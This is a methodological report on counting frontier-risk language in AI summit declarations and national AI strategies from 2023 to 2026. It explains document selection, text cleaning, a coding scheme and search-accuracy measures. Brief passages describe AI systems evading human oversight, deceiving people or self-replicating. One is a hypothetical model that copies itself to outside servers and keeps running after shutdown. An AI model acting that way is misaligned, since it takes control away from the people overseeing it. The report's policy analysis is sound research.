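# Measuring frontier-risk language in AI summit declarations and national AI strategies, 2023 to 2026

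## The summits, the strategies and the question to be answered

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence since late 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. At each one, a group of governments endorsed a joint declaration or statement. Individual countries also published AI strategies during these years. Commentators have concluded from these documents that governments spoke openly about the gravest dangers of advanced AI in 2023 and have since stopped. That may be right, but the case for it relies heavily on impressions and a few striking word counts, and it combines several claims that need different evidence.

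### Four summits, and a fifth in 2027

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes plans for around 100 participants and a focus on two dangers: misuse of models to help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and to each country's domestic policy. Any series that starts at Bletchley therefore starts with a summit deliberately focused on the most advanced models, so some later decline in frontier-risk language was close to inevitable.

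South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and digital ministers in person on the second. The summit's name no longer included the word "safety", and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal priorities. Seoul also produced more documents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three: a leaders' declaration, an annex to it, and a ministerial statement that a larger group of countries signed.

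France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Discussion covered five themes (public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance), none of which was devoted to the dangers that had filled the Bletchley agenda. In the opening paragraph of the joint text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants put the public interest and the digital divide first.

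India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with a five-day programme starting on the 16th. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) billed it as the first global AI summit in the Global South. The organisers at IndiaAI built it on three "sutras" (people, planet, progress) and seven working groups, or "chakras", one of them called "Safe and Trusted AI". According to their background note, that group would mainly spread tools for auditing, bias detection, privacy and pre-release testing to countries that lack them. The summit was much larger than the one at Bletchley. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a Brookings commentary, put attendance at 300,000 and called the event more of a tradeshow than a policy conference. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, put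 attendance at about 600,000.

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit.

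### The vocabulary

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most ...". It also includes some narrow systems, built for specific tasks, that could have comparable harmful capabilities.

The word "today's" means that the models this definition covers change over time, since a model at the frontier in November 2023 need not be there in 2026. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticized a similar phrase when AI companies adopted it in July 2023. He called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that would let existing models escape regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. This is a real problem for regulators,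 but it's almost a convenience when measuring what governments write, because the question is whether they wrote about the most capable models of the day, whichever those were.

The Bletchley signatories warned that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It would be catastrophic, for example, if a terrorist group used a model to design a new pathogen and started an epidemic with it, whereas a chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice does far less harm.

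Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys existing definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment backed by the UK government, defines it as systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

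Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers during a test and keeps running after its developer switches off the original. That immediately meets the EU wording, but whether it meets the 2026 wording depends on how hard the copies are to track down. Control can also be lost more slowly, without any system resisting, as people hand over more and more decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley, covered both kinds of loss.

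The Bletchley signatories wrote of "issues of control" and used none of these phrasings, so a search of their declaration for the exact words "loss of control" finds nothing.

Safety testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, preferably before its release. A recent example is the testing of Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic judged too dangerous to release. The UK's AI Security Institute got access to the model and within a week published an evaluation warning that it could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

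Frontier-risk language refers to passages about catastrophic or severe harm, loss of control, or safety testing of frontier AI. A phrase like "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is generic safety language. It doesn't specify a danger, so a government can endorse it with anything from pandemics to privacy in mind. Generic safety language needs its own count because it can hold steady or grow while frontier-risk language disappears.

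### Institutes, strategies and laws

The body that tested Mythos began as the AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute is a public or government-backed organisation that tests advanced models, researches their risks, and coordinates with its counterparts abroad. The UK founded its institute in November 2023 from an existing taskforce, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed body of its kind. At Seoul, leaders agreed to link the institutes in a network. The UK government expected the network to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to monitor incidents.

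Some of the institutes have since changed their names. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network now appears on the UK AI Security Institute's site as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A search of recent documents for "AI safety institute" will therefore miss institutes that still exist under new names.

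A national AI strategy is a published plan that sets out what a government wants from AI, where it will spend money and what each agency will do. The executive branch writes it, usually through a ministry or the office of the head of government. The French foreign ministry describes France's 2018 strategy as resting on the country's research base, more computing capacity and mass adoption of AI across the economy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was an architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The UK's counterpart is the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

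Unlike a strategy, a law goes through a legislature, can impose duties on companies and citizens, and is enforceable in court. It also normally stays in force until the legislature changes it. The EU's AI Act is an example. A strategy by itself binds nobody outside government, and a new administration can replace it in its first months, so it shows a government's priorities better than it shows anyone's obligations. A country with a strict law on frontier models might also sensibly leave the subject out of its strategy. In that case, a count based on the strategy alone would find no mention of frontier risk, but that absence would mean very little.

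### The claim of a retreat, and the denial

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, began with a count. The word "safety" appears zero times in the Statement on AI for Prosperity that the leaders of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) issued in June 2025. Around that zero Kraus assembled a good deal more:

- the turn to economic opportunity at the Paris summit
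- the new names of the British and American institutes
- an accord on AI and elections, signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference, that expired with no effort to replace it
- a NATO plan that accepts some risk as the price of rapid adoption
- the European Commission's withdrawal of a directive on AI liability
- repeated delay to AI legislation in the UK

He gave the Trump administration much, but not all, of the credit or blame, because France had begun to question Europe's rules well before the 2024 election.

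The opening count is less conclusive than it sounds. The Council of the EU's timeline, *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*, includes in its summary of the same G7 meeting a promise to help smaller firms adopt "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The count and the summary can both be accurate, because Kraus counted the noun and the EU's summary has the adjective. The phrase is also generic safety language, so finding it would be little evidence that the G7 addressed frontier risk.

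A larger difficulty is that much of Kraus's evidence isn't about frontier safety. The Munich accord was about elections, and the topics that the British institute explicitly dropped were bias and freedom of speech. These are safety matters if AI safety means preventing harms from AI in general, which is how the UK government used the term in 2023, while admitting that it had no agreed definition. Kraus also listed exceptions to his thesis, including new state laws in the US, joint testing by several institutes and the *International AI Safety Report*, though he thought such cases were becoming rarer. And he was writing about liberal democracies. Counting could test the claim that governments, democratic or not, retreated from frontier safety after 2023, which is narrower in subject than Kraus's claim and wider in geography.

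Seven months later, after New Delhi, Brookings published its commentary with a section headed "AI safety abides". Its evidence is mixed too. It cites a generic sentence in the New Delhi declaration about secure, trustworthy and robust AI. It also cites April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office on how federal agencies should use AI. Brookings says this guidance gives force to the AI Action Plan, but the White House published the plan three months after the guidance, and an agency's rules for its own software have little to do with catastrophic risk. Two other items are more relevant. The renamed American institute still convenes the international network, and Yoshua Bengio presented the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi. He led the expert panel behind the report, which covers model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

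Brookings and Kraus disagree less than their headlines suggest. Brookings accepts that safety is no longer the organising theme of the summits and that the spread and adoption of AI have replaced it. It says the technical work of testing and standards continues. Kraus knew about much of that work and counted it as the exception.

### Three questions

Kraus and Brookings both move freely between what governments signed together, what one government wrote by itself, and what it did. There are three separate questions to answer: whether the joint texts changed, whether a given country's own wording changed, and whether its policy changed.

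This report assesses the wording of the joint texts under one set of written rules and expresses the results as rates per 1,000 words, because the texts differ in length. Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four declarations and found none in the last. Such a result can't be taken as evidence about any one country, since each summit had a different host and a different set of signatories. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that the summits so far "reflected the character of their hosts". If so, the joint texts could have changed a great deal without any government changing its position.

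Measuring change in a country's wording requires comparing an earlier and a later government document of the same kind. Comparing a minister's speech at Bletchley with a growth plan from 2025 would show only that people discuss safety more at a safety summit than in a growth plan. Even when the documents are of the same kind, if an election fell between them, a change in the state's wording may not mean that any individual changed their opinion.

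Evidence of policy consists of budgets, the mandates of public bodies, completed tests, and laws that governments passed, delayed or withdrew. Strategies and declarations announce policy but are weak evidence that governments carried it out. The UK, for example, declined to sign the Paris statement, complaining among other things that it did not go far enough on national security. Within days it removed "Safety" from its institute's name, and a year later it endorsed a New Delhi text that does not contain the word. The wording alone suggests a retreat, but the same institute went on to evaluate Mythos.

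Governments can also endorse warnings about frontier risk while opposing binding rules. France, Germany and Italy all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, including its language on catastrophic harm. Kraus recounts that late that year the three jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

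## Choosing the documents and preparing the text

To test the claim that governments have retreated from frontier-risk language, a researcher has to choose the documents and convert them into searchable text. Either task can make that language appear to decline when it hasn't. The procedure has five steps, and their order matters because a researcher who has already seen the counts can usually find a reason to prefer one document over another.

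1. List every document that might belong in the comparison.
2. Write down a rule for inclusion, apply it to the whole list, and note what it excluded.
3. Save one version of each document, with its address and the date of the download.
4. Clean the text.
5. Record the length of the cleaned text in words.

### From a list to a rule

The best place to start is the host's own record of a summit. For Seoul, that's the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which collects the announcements. For New Delhi, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists 12 documents, including the declaration, a set of company pledges, a charter on access to AI resources and a guidance note on AI governance. Titles are a poor basis for choosing from such a list. The only one of the 12 with the word "safety" is *AI and Child Safety*, while anything about testing advanced models is more likely to be in the governance note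 or the framework for a "Trusted AI Commons".

A better rule is to count a document as a joint text if governments themselves endorsed it, as a declaration or statement, in connection with the summit. This excludes documents that a declaration merely mentions. The New Delhi declaration "takes note of" or "recognizes" many of the summit's other outputs and describes most of them as voluntary, so a government could endorse the declaration without adopting their contents. The charter is a harder case. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it in its own right, so it counts as a joint text, but it should be treated separately because a much smaller group endorsed it.

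### Three texts from Seoul

Three documents from the AI Seoul Summit meet the inclusion criteria. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration and its annexed statement of intent on AI safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

The leaders' declaration refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" but names no catastrophic risk. It mentions frontier AI only to recognise the responsibility of the organisations that build it and to note some company pledges. The annex, which proposes the network of safety institutes, contains very little about what could go wrong.

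The ministers were far more specific. They wrote that a model might help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier models would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

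The choice of document can change the trend, as a search for "severe" and "catastrophic" shows. The Bletchley Declaration uses "catastrophic" once and "severe" not at all. The leaders' declaration and its annex use neither word. The Ministerial Statement uses "severe" eight times in about 1,750 words. The count therefore falls to zero from Bletchley to the leaders' declaration but rises steeply from Bletchley to the Ministerial Statement, even allowing for the statement's greater length.

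Searching for "AI safety" reverses the ranking of the Seoul texts. The phrase occurs about 26 times per 1,000 words in the annex, 10 times in the leaders' declaration and 5 times in the Ministerial Statement, which contains the most discussion of grave dangers.

Either of the main Seoul texts is a reasonable choice. Leaders outrank ministers, and Singh and colleagues used the leaders' declaration. But 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the Ministerial Statement is the closer match in breadth (China, which endorsed the Bletchley text, is missing from both Seoul lists). The safest course is to run the series once with each text separately and once with all three together. In this small test, the leaders' declaration had less about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration, and the Ministerial Statement, issued the next day, had more.

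Later summits should be treated the same way. Counting Seoul's second-day text but only the headline declaration from New Delhi would give Seoul an extra document in which frontier-risk language could appear. The New Delhi charter should therefore get its own entry, even if it contains nothing relevant.

### What the companies promised

Companies made pledges at both summits. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed that before the Paris summit they would publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would check whether a model was approaching them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy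 a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments also have "frontier" in the title, but their subject is different. According to Singh and colleagues, 13 developers signed, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the findings are meant to provide evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also promised more testing across languages and cultures. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* quotes India's IT minister as saying the aim was for AI to work effectively in different languages and real-world uses.

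In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, published in Fortune, Nolan (2026) nevertheless called these promises "a pair of safety commitments". Her article also quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He complained that participants had discussed loss of control in the corridors but that it "didn't make it to the official outcome".

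The pledge on language testing is a borderline case. As the minister and the press described it, the pledge is about usefulness. A later brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, links to the New Delhi commitments. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites emerging evidence that models' safety performance can get worse outside English, so a multilingual test may well be a test for dangerous capabilities. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It would still be wrong to use the Forum's later interest to interpret the original pledge.

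Company pledges need a separate series, mainly because governments didn't make them. They are easy to mistake for government commitments. The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), for example, reported that "participating nations" had agreed to the New Delhi pledges. The Seoul leaders only noted the companies' commitments. The Seoul pledges deal almost entirely with frontier risk, so adding them to the government texts would raise Seoul's figure and make the later fall look much larger.

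The company series also has selection problems. It could begin before Seoul, with the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which companies promised to share information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both a Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so a researcher has to decide which of the two the New Delhi text should follow in the series. A new pledge about usage data also does not cancel an earlier one about severe risks.

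### Matched pairs of national documents

Summit texts are roughly comparable with one another, but a government publishes white papers, strategies, spending plans, guidelines and brochures, often from different ministries. A white paper on regulation has to describe the harms that new rules would prevent, while an investment plan has to explain why data centres or training deserve money. Comparing an early white paper with a later investment plan would therefore probably make the government appear less concerned about risk over time, and comparing them in the opposite order would make it appear more concerned.

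For example, on 5 November 2025 India's Press Information Bureau (2025) announced the India AI Governance Guidelines, a framework for "safe, inclusive, and responsible AI adoption". A February 2026 brief from the bureau covers hiring growth, support for 500 PhD scholars and a programme that sends Indian start-ups to Paris. Comparing the two would make it seem that India had lost interest in safety within three months.

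The two documents in a matched pair should be of the same kind, carry similar authority, and be complete and final. Ideally, the later document is a strategy that explicitly replaces the earlier one. A country without a matched pair should be left out of the comparison, with the reason noted.

Differences in length cause another error. Suppose a 20-page strategy has 8,000 words, a 200-page one has 80,000, and each mentions loss of control eight times. The raw counts are equal, but the rates are 1 and 0.1 per 1,000 words. The rate is the fairer measure, but it can mislead when documents differ in scope. The long strategy may have chapters on farming and hospitals that the short one lacks, and these lower its rate even if it discusses loss of control better. Reporting the number of passages alongside the rate helps readers notice this effect.

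A count of zero needs particular care in a short text, because it can easily arise by chance. If a government mentions frontier risk once per 1,000 words on average, and the mentions fall at random, the chance that a text of *n* words contains none is *e*^(−*n*/1,000). That's about 0.03% for 8,000 words and 41% for 900 words, roughly the length of the New Delhi declaration. Real mentions cluster in a few paragraphs, so zeros should be even more common. But negotiators often argue over every line of a declaration, so an absence may be deliberate, which this calculation can't detect.

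### Which copy of the document

Websites publish the Seoul Declaration in at least three lengths. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) contains only the leaders' nine paragraphs, about 680 words. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), has its own page, so it's easy to leave out. The Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) has the declaration and the annex in one file of about 1,110 words. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also includes the Ministerial Statement on the same page, for a total of nearly 2,900 words.

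Singh and colleagues count 14 references to AI safety in the Seoul text and cite the British page. The exact phrase "AI safety" occurs 7 times in that page's numbered paragraphs, 18 times if the annex is included and 27 times across all three documents. They don't state a counting rule, so it isn't clear how they reached 14.

Governments also amend pages after publication. According to the update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added more companies on 7 February 2025. AGORA's copy, collected in September 2024, still lists the original 16 companies. Singh and colleagues cite a page for the Bletchley Declaration that the government last updated on 13 February 2025, fifteen months after the summit. The change may have been trivial, but checking that requires a saved copy of the earlier page.

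The list of New Delhi endorsers changed within days. The "88 countries" in an early headline were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the text of Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which has a similar headline. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February. According to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*, the government's press bureau updated its 21 February release to match, so the release now contains information from after that date. The list on the Indian foreign ministry's page for the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). Singh and colleagues give "92 countries, the EU,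 and the IFAD", which counts the two organisations twice.

Other copies differ from the adopted text. An AI Impact Summit draft among the EU Council's documents leaves the number of countries blank. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* mixes a summary with sentences from the declaration, so a program would count some of the declaration's ideas twice.

### Cleaning the text

In the Australian copy of the leaders' declaration, 22 of the 35 instances of "AI" are typed with a lower-case L instead of a capital I, a difference that is almost invisible on screen. The phrase "AI safety" occurs seven times, but a search finds only the one in "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" because the other six contain the error. The Japanese foreign ministry's file has the same fault. The British page has the correct letters throughout, so a search there finds all seven. Someone who worked from the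 Australian page could mistake the typing error for a sharp drop in safety language.

Replacing every "Al" with "AI" would fix this file but damage others, because "Al" is a normal part of Arabic names. It's safer to replace it only where it stands alone and then check each change manually. Running the same search on copies from two different sites is also worthwhile, because it takes only a few minutes and a difference as large as one match against seven is easy to notice.

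Line breaks cause smaller losses. The Japanese file has "AI" at the end of one line and "Safety Summit" at the start of the next, so a search that doesn't treat a line break as a space will miss "AI Safety Summit". Hyphens cause errors too. The Australian page has "governmentbacked", while the Japanese file splits "government-backed" across two lines.

Titles, page headers and footnotes can also change the count. The annex has "AI Safety" in its title, and including that title raises the count from 11 to 12. In a long strategy, a title repeated at the top of every page could add a hundred instances. Footnotes that cite works such as the *International AI Safety Report* also add instances, and according to AGORA, its copies may omit footnotes, so two copies of one document can give different totals. In the body of the leaders' declaration, three of the seven instances are part of names (a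 summit, a set of pledges and the annex). Those can stay, but it should be possible to count the text with and without them.

Lists of signatories mostly affect a document's word count. The New Delhi declaration has just under 900 words, and the names below it add about 100, which would lower every rate by a tenth. If the program also counts the numbers in the list, the reduction is closer to a fifth. The Seoul texts name their signatories in the opening sentence, so cutting everything after the conclusion removes the names from the New Delhi declaration but not from the Seoul texts. The rates are consistent only if the names are removed from both before the words are counted.

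### Translation

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) offers a useful model for handling strategies in other languages. It compares the AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait), using documents in English and Arabic. Professional translators put all the Arabic texts into English. The team then used back-translation, which means translating the English back into Arabic to compare it with the source and find lost meanings. They also built a glossary of key AI terms in both languages.

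The glossary is especially important for frontier-risk language. The German word *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, as can the Chinese *anquan*. If one translator writes "safety" in the earlier document and another writes "security" in the later one, a country will seem to have followed Britain's change of vocabulary even though its own wording stayed the same. Back-translation might not catch this, because both English words translate back into the same original word. Choosing the English equivalent in advance, and using the same translator and glossary for both documents in a matched pair, solves the problem. An official translation of one document can't be fairly compared with a machine translation of the other.

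Some of the Gulf documents contained text as images, and the team used character-recognition software for about 17% of the material. They estimated the error rate at under 5%. If 5% of characters were wrong, about a third of the instances of "AI safety" in that material would contain at least one mistake, and an exact search would miss them. If 5% of whole words were wrong, the search would miss about a tenth.

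Albous and colleagues' selection of documents is less convincing than their translation. Their written criteria were good. A document had to be a national AI strategy from a Gulf state, be published between 2018 and 2024, address AI governance, and exist in English or Arabic. Six documents qualified, but the team excluded ten others for "lack of relevance", a reason that another researcher couldn't apply independently. They also write that all six states have comprehensive strategies, and elsewhere that Bahrain doesn't have one, so the document representing Bahrain may not be the same kind of text as the other five.

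## Defining what counts and coding it reliably

Once the text is clean, someone has to decide which sentences count as frontier-risk language. Careful readers disagree about some sentences, and a word search makes mistakes that no reader would. The readers need written rules (the codebook), and the search needs a list of words and phrases (the dictionary). As with the choice of documents, it's best to finish both before counting anything.

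### A codebook with four categories

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found the same name used for different risks and different names used for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, could mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. "Safety" is at least as ambiguous. The codebook below therefore defines each category by what a sentence is about, and the search terms only help to find candidate sentences.

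| Category | Definition | Search terms | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or severe harm | Advanced AI could cause death or damage on a very large scale, by itself or through misuse | catastroph\*, severe, existential, extinction, biological weapon\*, chemical weapon\* | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Bletchley) | "the broad range of risks from AI" (Seoul leaders) |
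| Loss of control | People could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system | control, oversight, misalign\*, decept\*, replicat\*, shut down | A model might "evade human oversight" (Seoul ministers) | "Humans should always be in control of AI systems and their use" (Bahrain) |
| Safety testing | Someone examines frontier models, or ought to, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | test\*, evaluat\*, red team\*, threshold\*, dangerous capabilit\* | "Developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release" (invented) | "The ministry will test a chatbot that answers tax questions" (invented) |
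| Generic safety language | AI should be safe, secure or trustworthy, without mention of a particular danger | safe\*, secur\*, trustworth\*, responsible | "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (G7 summary) | "social safety nets" (Seoul ministers) |

An asterisk stands for any ending, so "catastroph\*" matches both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic". Albous and colleagues quote the sentence from Bahrain's strategy in their comparison of the Gulf states.

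A few rules go with the table:

- The unit is the sentence. A coder can read the surrounding paragraph to work out what a sentence means, but marks only the sentence.
- A sentence can belong to more than one frontier-risk category. It counts once towards the total.
- A sentence is generic safety language only if it fits none of the other categories.
- Names of institutes, summits and documents go on a separate list. "AI Safety Institute" alone is not a passage about testing.
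- A sentence doesn't need the word "frontier" if the danger it describes clearly involves very capable AI.
- A sentence that plays down a danger still counts, but the coder records that it does so.

The rule about "frontier" matters because authors are often vague about which systems they mean. Slattery and colleagues found that 27 of the 74 frameworks they reviewed didn't explicitly define the type of AI they covered, and the others used labels ranging from "advanced AI" to "AI assistant".

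Recording each sentence's stance also matters, because a strategy might mention catastrophic risk only to call it science fiction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Unmitigated?*, when they coded the public documents of 200 large companies. They counted a statement only if the company "recognizes the existence or relevance of an AI risk", whether or not it described a response. This definition also suits governments, because a ministry can acknowledge that models might help someone build a weapon without proposing to do anything about it. Coders can then record the wording separately from the policy.

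"Severe" is the hardest word to define. The expert survey that accompanied *Unmitigated?* gave more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Declarations rarely contain numbers like these, so a coder has to rely on the government's adjectives or the type of danger. Under this codebook, a sentence about AI and biological weapons qualifies even if it doesn't contain the word "severe", and a mention of "a severe shortage of engineers" doesn't qualify.

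### Hard cases

A search for "control" alone would miss a relevant sentence in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and find the irrelevant one from Bahrain. The Seoul ministers wrote that a model might "evade human oversight", which is loss of control by almost any definition, though the phrase doesn't contain the word "control". The Bahrain sentence contains "in control of AI systems", but it's a principle for using AI and describes no danger of losing control, so it counts as generic safety language under these rules.

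The ministers also described the risk of a model escaping oversight as severe, so their sentence belongs under both severe harm and loss of control. Adding the two categories together would count it twice, so the total has to be a count of sentences.

Counting the word "safety" produces more obvious errors. The statement mentions social safety nets, which are about welfare, and safety from disasters, where AI is used to protect people from other hazards. Searching for the exact phrase "AI safety" avoids both errors but misses "safe AI" and "the safety of frontier models".

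The ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risks is harder to classify. A threshold is of little use unless someone tests models against it, so a coder could reasonably mark the sentence as safety testing. This codebook counts it as severe harm, and also as safety testing only if the sentence mentions assessing a model. The opposite rule would be defensible, but the choice matters less than writing one rule down and applying it to every document. A coder who applies a looser standard to Seoul than to New Delhi will find a decline that results from the coding.

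This codebook defines its own categories because the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, which has 24 subdomains with published definitions, divides risks differently. Its "dangerous capabilities" subdomain includes both weapons development and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), which this codebook separates. It also splits loss of control between AI that pursues its own goals and people who hand too many decisions to machines. The definitions are still useful for drafting, although Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users can apply them reliably.

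### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a search's results that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant passages that the search finds.

Suppose 10 sentences in a statement are about loss of control. A search for "control" returns 8 sentences, of which 6 are relevant and 2 are about people's control over their personal data. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, because the search missed 4 relevant sentences. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here that's 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

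A plausible count is no evidence that a dictionary works, because wrongly included sentences can offset missed ones. In this example, the raw count of 8 is close to the true figure of 10, even though a quarter of the results are wrong and the search missed nearly half of the relevant sentences. A search that returned 10 sentences, only 6 of them relevant, would produce the correct total.

The search for "AI safety" in the Australian copy of the Seoul leaders' declaration had perfect precision but very low recall, because a mistyped letter hid most of the instances. Coders can easily check precision by reading the search results, but they have to read the rest of the document to find missed passages.

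Adding "oversight" to the dictionary might raise the number of results in the first example from 8 to 15, 9 of them relevant. Precision would fall to 60% and recall would rise to 90%. This is worthwhile when measuring frontier-risk language, because a person can discard six false hits in a minute or two, while a missed passage could lead to a false claim that a government never mentioned the subject. The dictionary should therefore be broad, and someone should read every sentence it matches.

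### Vocabulary drift

As governments adopt new terms (vocabulary drift), a dictionary fixed in 2023 will gradually lose recall. The renamed institutes are the obvious case, and the new name of their international network doesn't contain "safety", "frontier" or "testing".

A difference in recall between years can create a false trend. Suppose the 2023 documents and the 2026 documents each contain 20 relevant sentences in total and the same number of words. If recall is 80% for the 2023 set and 40% for the 2026 set, the count falls from 16 to 8 even though the amount of frontier-risk language hasn't changed.

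Precision can drift as well. The company pledges from Seoul and New Delhi both have "frontier" in their titles, but only Seoul's are about severe risks. A search for the word would count both and so hide a decline in frontier-risk language.

The remedy for a 2023 dictionary that misses newer terms is to read some documents from every year, add the new terms, and run the expanded dictionary on the whole collection, including the oldest texts. Applying the new terms only to newer documents would bias the comparison towards finding an increase. The 2023 dictionary is still worth running, because a decline that appears with it but not with the expanded one means that governments have changed their wording but are still discussing the subject.

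### Word counts and TF-IDF

A plain word count needs only clean text and a dictionary. It takes little work, anyone can repeat it, and readers can see exactly what was counted. But it doesn't distinguish a warning from a dismissal, or the different meanings of "safety" in "safety net" and "safety test".

Some researchers weight terms, usually with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies how often a term appears in a document by a measure of how rare it is across the collection. Albous and colleagues applied a version of this to ethical principles in six Gulf strategies. They set the first factor to 1 if a strategy mentioned a principle and 0 if it didn't. The second factor was ln(6/*df*), where *df* is the number of strategies that mention the principle.

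All six strategies mention privacy, so its weight is ln(6/6), or zero. Three mention robustness and safety, which has a weight of 0.69. Benefit to humanity appears only in Qatar's strategy, so its weight is 1.79, the highest possible with six documents. The weights measure how distinctive a principle is, not how much attention governments gave it. In this version of the measure, ten pages on privacy would score the same as one mention.

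TF-IDF would be especially misleading for the summits. If all four declarations warned of catastrophic harm, the weight of that warning would be ln(4/4), or zero. If only the Bletchley Declaration did, the weight would be ln(4/1), or about 1.39. Bletchley's score would rise because governments dropped the subject at later summits, even though its own text hadn't changed. A rate per 1,000 words doesn't have this problem.

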